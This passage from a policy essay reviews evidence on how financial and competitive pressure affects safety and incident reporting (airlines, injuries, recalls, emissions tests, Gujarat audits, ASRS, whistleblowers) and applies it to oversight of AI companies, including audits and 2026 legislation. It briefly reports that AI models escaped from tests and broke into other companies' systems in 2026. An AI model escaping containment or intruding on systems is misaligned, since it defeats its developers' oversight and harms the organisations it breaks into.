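That reply saves the idea of a corporate vice but makes it less informative. If Boeing's vice is that it becomes careless when it is in a hurry, calling this a vice adds little to saying that hurry made Boeing careless. The word adds something only if companies, or parts of them, consistently respond differently to the same pressure. BP's refineries at Cherry Point and Texas City had very different safety records, which suggests that such habits may belong to a site more than to a whole company. Boeing's handling of its removal instruction is a stronger example of a vice, because the company kept responding to workers' confusion by revising the instruction before, during and after the pandemic, while many of its experienced workers left.

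## Evidence from many firms: does financial pressure lower safety and reporting?

BP's two refineries behaved differently under the same owner, but two sites are too few to show what financial pressure usually does. All seven cases went wrong, and nobody holds an inquiry into a refinery that cut its budget without an accident, so a common but harmless condition could look like a cause. Suppose 80% of all companies work to tight deadlines, and deadlines have no effect on safety. About 80% of disasters would still involve tight deadlines, and seven randomly chosen disasters would all involve them about one time in five.

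Economists try to avoid this problem by comparing large numbers of firms, including those that had no accident.

### Firms that are short of money

Airlines are useful for testing this because they cannot easily hide a crash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and counted accidents, meaning events with deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage to the aircraft. Airlines tended to have more accidents after a less profitable year. An airline with an operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) 7.6 percentage points higher had, on average, a 7.4% lower accident rate the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

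That estimate is only just distinguishable from chance. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This counts against the idea that the link exists only because some airlines have good managers, who both make money and prevent accidents. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest.

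Injuries at work are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can study them across many industries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched US government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. This effect is modest, but larger than earlier estimates for a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

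Debt and injuries could also have a common cause. Heavy machinery, for example, is dangerous to work with and easy to borrow against. Cohn and Wardlaw reduced this problem by comparing each workplace with itself, but they still warn against treating the debt result as strong evidence of cause and effect. They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash firms had, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with safety:

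- In 2004 Congress gave firms a temporary tax break on profits they brought home from abroad.
- The credit crisis of 2007–08 hurt firms that happened to have large debts falling due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

Across the three events, injuries generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that increasing cash flow by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much firms differ, would cut injuries by 8–12%. The oil test involved only 19 companies. But the three events affected different firms, so a single hidden factor is unlikely to explain all the results.

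Lenders may be part of the explanation. When a firm breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more control over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made work less safe for ordinary employees.

Debt also seems to affect customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more product recalls and more serious ones. Recalls are an ambiguous measure of defects, because a recall usually requires both a defect and a company willing to admit it. But firms close to bankruptcy have more reason than most to put off a costly recall, so if they still recall more products, they probably have more defects.

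An earlier study contradicts these results. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that the study did not compare each firm with itself over time. They also point out that a firm can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule, such as by giving new staff too little training.

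### Firms that are close to a target or very busy

A profitable firm can be under pressure too. eBay's share price fell 22% after its results for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below analysts' forecasts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Firms that exactly meet their forecasts have often strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or only just beat their forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. They studied 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, according to the blog Metroforensics (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or only just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, OHS Insider reported.

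Among firms that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where employees had produced more. Caskey and Ozel think managers and workers overlook safety in these periods because the target is close and the cost of an injury is delayed and hard to see. That would be a failure to recognize the risk, but the data would look the same if managers recognized it and took it anyway, because injury records do not show what anyone believed.

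The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This fits a simple model in which companies do more to prevent harm when they bear more of its cost.

Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 also suggests that accidents are more likely when a company is close to its target. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University (BYU), which announced the results. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that accidents rise as profits fall, but the two studies cover different periods, and Madsen measured profits against each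 airline's own goal. An airline that has clearly missed its goal for the year may also stop cutting corners to reach it, though this is a guess.

Data from mines can help separate the effects of a shortage of money from those of a heavy workload. When metal prices rise, a mine has more money for safety, but it also loses more money for each hour it stops work. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that price rises substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines. Events that gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable reduced injuries. On balance, the mines were more dangerous in a boom, even though they had more money to spend on safety. The same may be true of an AI company that can easily pay for more testing but loses more money with each week of delay.

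Similarly, *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* found that recalls for manufacturing faults were more common when North American car plants ran closer to full capacity.

The newest of these studies, by Davies, Park and Stansbury, examined minimum wage increases in California between 2000 and 2019. The Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected cost* (2026) reports that a 10% increase was associated with about 4% more injuries among low-wage workers. The most likely reason, according to MIT Sloan's *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries*, is that employers offset the higher wages by having people work faster. A minimum wage increase puts pressure on costs as a profit target does, but it comes from outside the firm.

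### Fewer accidents or fewer reports?

Most of these studies depend on someone recording the harm, and pressure can also affect what gets recorded. Suppose a factory has 100 incidents in a year and its staff report 80 of them. The next year it has 120 incidents, but staff are busier and more worried about their jobs, and they report only 60. The official count falls by 25%, while the real number rises by 20%.

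Rose ran into this problem with airline incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. In the early 1980s the airlines in the sample reported roughly 25 to 30 incidents for every accident. The count depended heavily on how closely incidents were monitored. Reports of near-collisions rose in the mid-1980s after air traffic control centres adopted software that detected them automatically. On international flights, airlines reported only 1–5% of the incidents Rose would have expected on comparable domestic flights, probably in part because the FAA had less chance of noticing an omission.

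Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, but not clearly with more accidents. One possible explanation is that a large airline reports incidents more conscientiously when it has more money. If so, its incident record would look better when its profits fell. Rose could not separate differences in reporting from differences in danger, but suggests that airlines with a stronger commitment to safety may report a larger fraction of their incidents.

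Cohn and Wardlaw's injury figures came from logs that employers kept themselves. If firms with heavy debts leave more injuries out of their logs, the real effect of debt is larger than 5.6%. Injuries that caused at least a day off work are probably harder to leave out, and the increase for those was 6.5%. The difference is too small to prove that firms hid minor injuries.

Drug recalls make it easier to separate harm from reporting, because companies have more choice about some recalls than others. Ball, Shah and Wowak examined 939 recalls by 64 drug companies between 2002 and 2014. *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (Roddel, 2018) describes their finding that companies facing more competition had more recalls for faults that could kill or injure patients. Managers have little discretion over those recalls. But the same companies had fewer recalls for minor problems such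 as small labelling errors, where managers can decide no recall is necessary.

If competition had only lowered quality, both kinds of recall should have increased. Ball and colleagues suspect that managers under competitive pressure overlook minor problems. They did not observe those decisions, so competition may really reduce labelling errors, but it is hard to see why it would do so while making dangerous faults more common.

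A carmaker that finds a defect, even a serious one, can save its shareholders money by delaying its recall until a rival announces one. Recalls come in clusters, and the first company in a cluster can suffer a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than the companies that follow, according to Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*.

### When testers compete for customers

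Competition can also corrupt the tests. New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. A driver may reward the garage with repair work worth thousands of dollars a year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages. Each additional rival within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival led a garage to pass about one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

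Garages in busy areas might have passed more cars for innocent reasons, such as newer cars or better mechanics. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and then checked whether rivals mattered most where cheating would be easiest or most profitable:

| What differed | Larger effect of each extra rival | Smaller effect or none |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a mechanic could manipulate the test | Model years 1996–2000: 0.25 points | Model year 2001 and newer: none |
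| How much the garage needed new customers | New garages: 0.29 points | Established garages: 0.07 points |
| How likely drivers were to go elsewhere | Ordinary cars: 0.11 points | Luxury cars: no clear effect |
| Whether the garage served the public | Open to anyone: 0.09 points | Company fleets only: no increase |

This whole pattern would be difficult to explain if no one had cheated. The first comparison is especially convincing because the effect of competition disappeared with model year 2001, when the rules for the computer test became stricter.

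The drivers in New York wanted a false pass, whereas an airline doesn't want to buy an unsafe plane. The drivers are more like an AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator. If several evaluators want the contract, a strict one risks losing it. This is a reason to worry about a competitive market in AI testing, although a developer that expects regulators or customers to check the results would gain less from a lenient evaluator than a driver gains from a lenient garage.

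### Learning from a serious error, then forgetting

Companies do respond to disasters, at least for a while. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler studied 146 drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of them had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug or add a severe warning to its label. According to UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, these companies then applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but the extra caution faded over time.

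The researchers attribute the fading to staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, impatient investors and the complacency that follows a quiet period, only some of which are commercial pressures. The number of trials could also fall without anyone forgetting anything, because a company that has to withdraw a drug may need to run extra trials to find out what went wrong, and the number will drop when those finish. The study also measured how much attention companies paid to safety, not how safe their drugs were.

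Still, the pattern is a reason not to judge a company by what it does just after an accident. Several of the AI companies' pauses in 2026 came soon after their models had escaped from tests or broken into other companies' systems. We would expect companies to be most cautious then, so the pauses are weak evidence of what they will do after two years without an incident.

### Where pressure did no harm

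Financial markets sometimes seem to improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more stock analysts had fewer injuries, especially where unions were weak, and that managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts took part. These findings could be compatible with Caskey and Ozel's, even though analysts also produce the forecasts that firms strain to meet. More analysts may mean more people asking difficult questions all year, while the pressure to meet a forecast may harm safety mainly when a firm is about to miss it.

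Good internal information may also help prevent injuries. CPA Practice Advisor's *More Rigorous Accounting Leads to Fewer Workplace Injuries, Study Finds* (2022) describes a study of 1,300 firms, which found fewer injuries at those that restated their earnings less often or forecast them more accurately. Danye Wang, one of the researchers, thinks rigorous accounting shows managers the full cost of injuries. But competent managers might just be good at both accounting and safety, the same objection Rose had to deal with.

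Competition does not always lower safety either. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and Rose found no sign that accident risk increased afterward. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that competition often improves quality, including patients' health. The effect probably depends a lot on what customers want and what they can see. Airline passengers care a great deal about safety, yet Savage, who studies the economics of transport safety, observes that airlines rarely compete on it openly.

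Firms also have a financial reason to prevent injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower market value. If that reflects the cost of injuries, cutting safety often leaves shareholders worse off too, and managers who do it may be misjudging the firm's interests.

### From injuries to disasters

Much of this evidence concerns injuries to workers, and Texas City had a low injury rate even though there was a serious danger of explosion. If a firm in debt has 5.6% more injuries, its risk of a catastrophe could be unchanged or far higher. The studies of plane accidents and product recalls are more relevant to the seven cases, but there are fewer of them, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest airlines, which most resemble Boeing or BP in size.

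None of these studies measured the safety of AI models, and they would be hard to repeat for the companies that build the most capable models. Rose had 726 yearly records from 35 airlines and still could not say with confidence whether profits mattered more at small airlines than at large ones. Following ten AI companies for five years would provide only 50 records. Researchers would also need a measure of harm that, like airline crashes, the companies could not easily hide.

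## What keeps safety information flowing under commercial pressure

It is possible to change who inspects a company, who pays the inspector and what employees risk when they report a problem, even though nobody can remove commercial pressure from a company to see whether its safety improves. Researchers tested one set of these changes in a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence for the other countermeasures is weaker.

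### Reports that the regulator cannot use

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that no mechanism existed for sharing the warning with other airlines.

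The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 as a response to this problem. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can use it to report hazards. The FAA helps fund the system, but NASA runs it, because the FAA decided that people would report more if their names never reached the agency that could punish them. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved, sends the slip with the reporter's name back to them as a receipt, and destroys the original report.

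Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the person meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
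- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality has limits too. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports (*ASRS Program Briefing*). ASRS can't order anyone to fix the problems it reports, and many of the fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather. The director of ASRS told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that its reports had also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which forbids pilots non-essential talk and tasks at critical moments such as landing. That rule is important, but the director had an interest in the programme's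 reputation, and these examples do not show how many accidents the reports have prevented.

The number of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. Reporting also depends on whether people know about ASRS and how serious they think an incident is, and some people report mainly to avoid a penalty. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports. According to the pilots' association AOPA, analysts choose only about 7% of them for the online database. For reasons like these, the FAA advises against using ASRS data to measure trends but considers it very useful for finding hazards. For example, a single report of an error in a chart is enough to make someone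 check it.

Safety reporting fails if nobody analyses the reports together. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, lists a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety problems. The FAA had data on repeated close encounters there but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports 15,214 close encounters, 85 of them serious.

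The FAA had mostly reviewed these events one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reported testimony that staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The FAA has no profits to protect, so a company could remove every financial reason to hide problems and still have managers who dislike bad figures.

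A system like ASRS would also protect some company employees less well than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Far fewer people at Boeing knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, so if one of them had reported it, their managers might have guessed who it was.

### Auditors the firm cannot choose

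ASRS depends on someone happening to notice a hazard. An auditor's job is to look for hazards, but the audited firm usually chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor the same incentive to be lenient as New York's emissions-testing garages. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to reduce that incentive.

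Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, even though they could lose their certification for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

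The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them, chosen at random, had to follow new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, not from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
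- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

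The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network Duflo and colleagues belong to, reports this as a 28% drop. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up where they expected the regulator to act on a truthful report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

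The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence that pollution fell. A few old-rule plants had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values shrinks the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution at the new-rule plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors after more than two years. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

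### What whistleblowers risk

If the normal channels fail, an employee can still take a warning outside them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually took it outside.

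Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. (Beri and Baker give ranges because their sources left some facts unclear.) Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. At least four people received death threats. Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

Employees can't use these figures to predict what would happen to them if they spoke up. Beri and Baker think the 13% is too low for whistleblowers in general, because anonymous ones are less likely to become famous. Studying famous cases may also exaggerate the retaliation, since a newspaper is more likely to cover an employee who was fired than one whose manager listened and fixed the problem. The sample also leaves out people who decided to keep quiet. But potential whistleblowers read about the same famous cases and may be frightened by them even if they aren't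 typical. At least 43% of the people in the sample feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report.

US financial law forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found such rewards make people more likely to report. It is less clear whether money weakens moral motives, which at least 87% of the sample seemed to have.

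A reward programme also has to handle the tips it attracts. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Its whistleblower programme has a staff of 30 to 50, so it receives about 500 or more tips a year per staff member. An employee who risks their career to report a problem and hears nothing back probably won't encourage colleagues to report.

### The power to stop a launch

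A warning can reach the right person and still have no effect, as happened at Thiokol. One remedy is to give a safety officer the authority to stop a launch. The evidence comes from accidents rather than experiments, and suggests that this authority alone is not enough.

Thiokol's managers briefly had something close to a veto over the *Challenger* launch. They gave it up, probably in part because they also had to keep NASA satisfied as a customer. NASA's launch director could have stopped the launch too, but never heard about the engineers' advice. A safety officer therefore needs to hear objections directly, and the officer's pay and promotion should not depend on the launch going ahead. Even then, a chief executive who finds the officer too cautious can replace them with someone more accommodating.

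A company can also require whoever makes the decision to answer each safety objection in writing, with reasons. Other people can check a written reason, so this would help the company interpret warnings as well as act on them. Marshall's engineers apparently never got an answer to their 1978 memo about the booster joint. This rule would have forced someone to explain why the joint was safe. Someone outside the project should also read the answers, because they can be wrong. The Boeing engineer who asked about repeated MCAS activation got an answer from a colleague who did not think it was a safety issue.

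AI companies' published policies contain little about such arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Only Anthropic described a senior executive responsible for risk in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A company may do more than it writes down, and OpenAI did slow the release of Astra in August 2026. But if the policy doesn't specify who can stop a launch, an employee with an objection may not know whom to convince.

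### Penalties that make it costly to know

Written objections can become evidence in court, which is one reason GM taught its engineers to avoid words like "defect". Liability can encourage a company to look for hazards, but it can also make the company afraid of finding them.

The earlier example of a $200 million test with a 5% chance of finding a serious defect shows both effects. A company that bore 30% of the harm would not run the test. If the courts made the company bear 60%, the test would be worth $250 million and the company would run it. But if finding the defect also exposed the company to $2 billion in fines and claims over products it had already sold, the test would be worth only $150 million, so the company would again not run it.

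A penalty for failing to test avoids this problem. If the company that bore 30% of the harm also had to pay a penalty of more than $2 billion whenever a defect it hadn't tested for caused harm, the test would be worth its cost. But a court would have to decide which tests the company should have run, which is fairly easy for an ignition switch with a written specification and much harder for a new kind of AI model.

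Regulators can also make it less risky for companies to admit problems. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) lets aircraft manufacturers report their own apparent violations. Companies sometimes report themselves, as Boeing did in nine of the 16 cases involving its instruction on removing parts. But AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, an article about a similar FAA programme, warns that the agency can still shut a company down if it decides the violation shows the company is not qualified. The FAA cannot reasonably promise to let an unqualified company keep operating, but this exception gives the companies with the worst problems the most reason to stay silent.

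### The rules for AI companies in late 2026

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection and setting up a system for reporting harm from AI after release. SB 53, which California passed later that year, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally, which matters after the incidents of 2026. The law also protects employees from retaliation if their work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. An engineer on another team who comes across a danger may not have the same protection.

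Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This is a small sum for a leading AI company. If California paid whistleblowers up to 30% of the fine, as the SEC does, the reward from one such fine would be at most $300,000, while some OpenAI employees have stood to lose shares worth millions. Because the fines apply to commitments that companies write themselves, they also give companies a reason to commit to less.

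The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. How the Commission will use these powers is not yet clear. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the kind of testing from which OpenAI's models escaped.

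In the United States, comparable federal rules were still proposals in early December 2026. One was a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to stop a release, as happened at Thiokol. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

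OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and in its safety policy that year Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Boeing also promised confidentiality for its Speak Up channel, but many employees did not trust the channel. The AI companies could make their channels easier to judge by publishing the outcomes of reports.

### Who would audit an AI company?

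*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. It describes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

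*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower approach, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to such reviews by 2025. The paper cites research suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

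Neither proposal makes auditors as independent as the Gujarat experiment did. The comparison with the broader one is:

| | Gujarat experiment | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a common pool | Disclosure of financial ties; urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company |
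| Check on the auditor | Repeat measurements of a random 20% of readings | A supervisory body that could withdraw accreditation |

AI companies might object to the cost. They have to pay the reviewer and set aside managers' and lawyers' time, and Homewood and colleagues think reviews may be too expensive for small companies. For a leading developer, a delayed launch would probably cost more than the review. A yearly review need not delay any particular launch, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They therefore want extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, which would bring back some of the delay.

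A more serious difficulty is that reviewers could leak an AI company's research methods or help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Other industries reduce such risks by making reviewers read documents in a secure room, recording which files they open and limiting what each person can see. METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data show that deep access is possible, although the public saw only a redacted version of the findings.

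Few people outside the companies could do this work, which is also a problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants by standard methods, so one could replace another. Random assignment would work less well if only two or three organisations could test a frontier model properly. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with a specialist evaluator such as METR, and Brundage and colleagues want a system of accreditation to help the field grow. Some of the people behind both proposals have an interest in the demand for audits because their employers could be paid to do them, but they also know the practical problems better than most.

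The strongest objection to compliance reviews is that a company could pass every one without becoming safer, because a review can be only as demanding as the framework it checks. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company complies whether or not it pauses. Reviewers would also have to judge whether the promises are adequate, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

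Under Gujarat's old audit system, plants submitted the required reports, but many of the readings were false. Back-checks, in which a second team went to the plant and measured again, helped to change that. A regulator could try something similar with AI by having another evaluator repeat a random share of the safety tests on the same version of a model. This would expose false or careless results, but not a hazard that neither evaluator had thought to test for.
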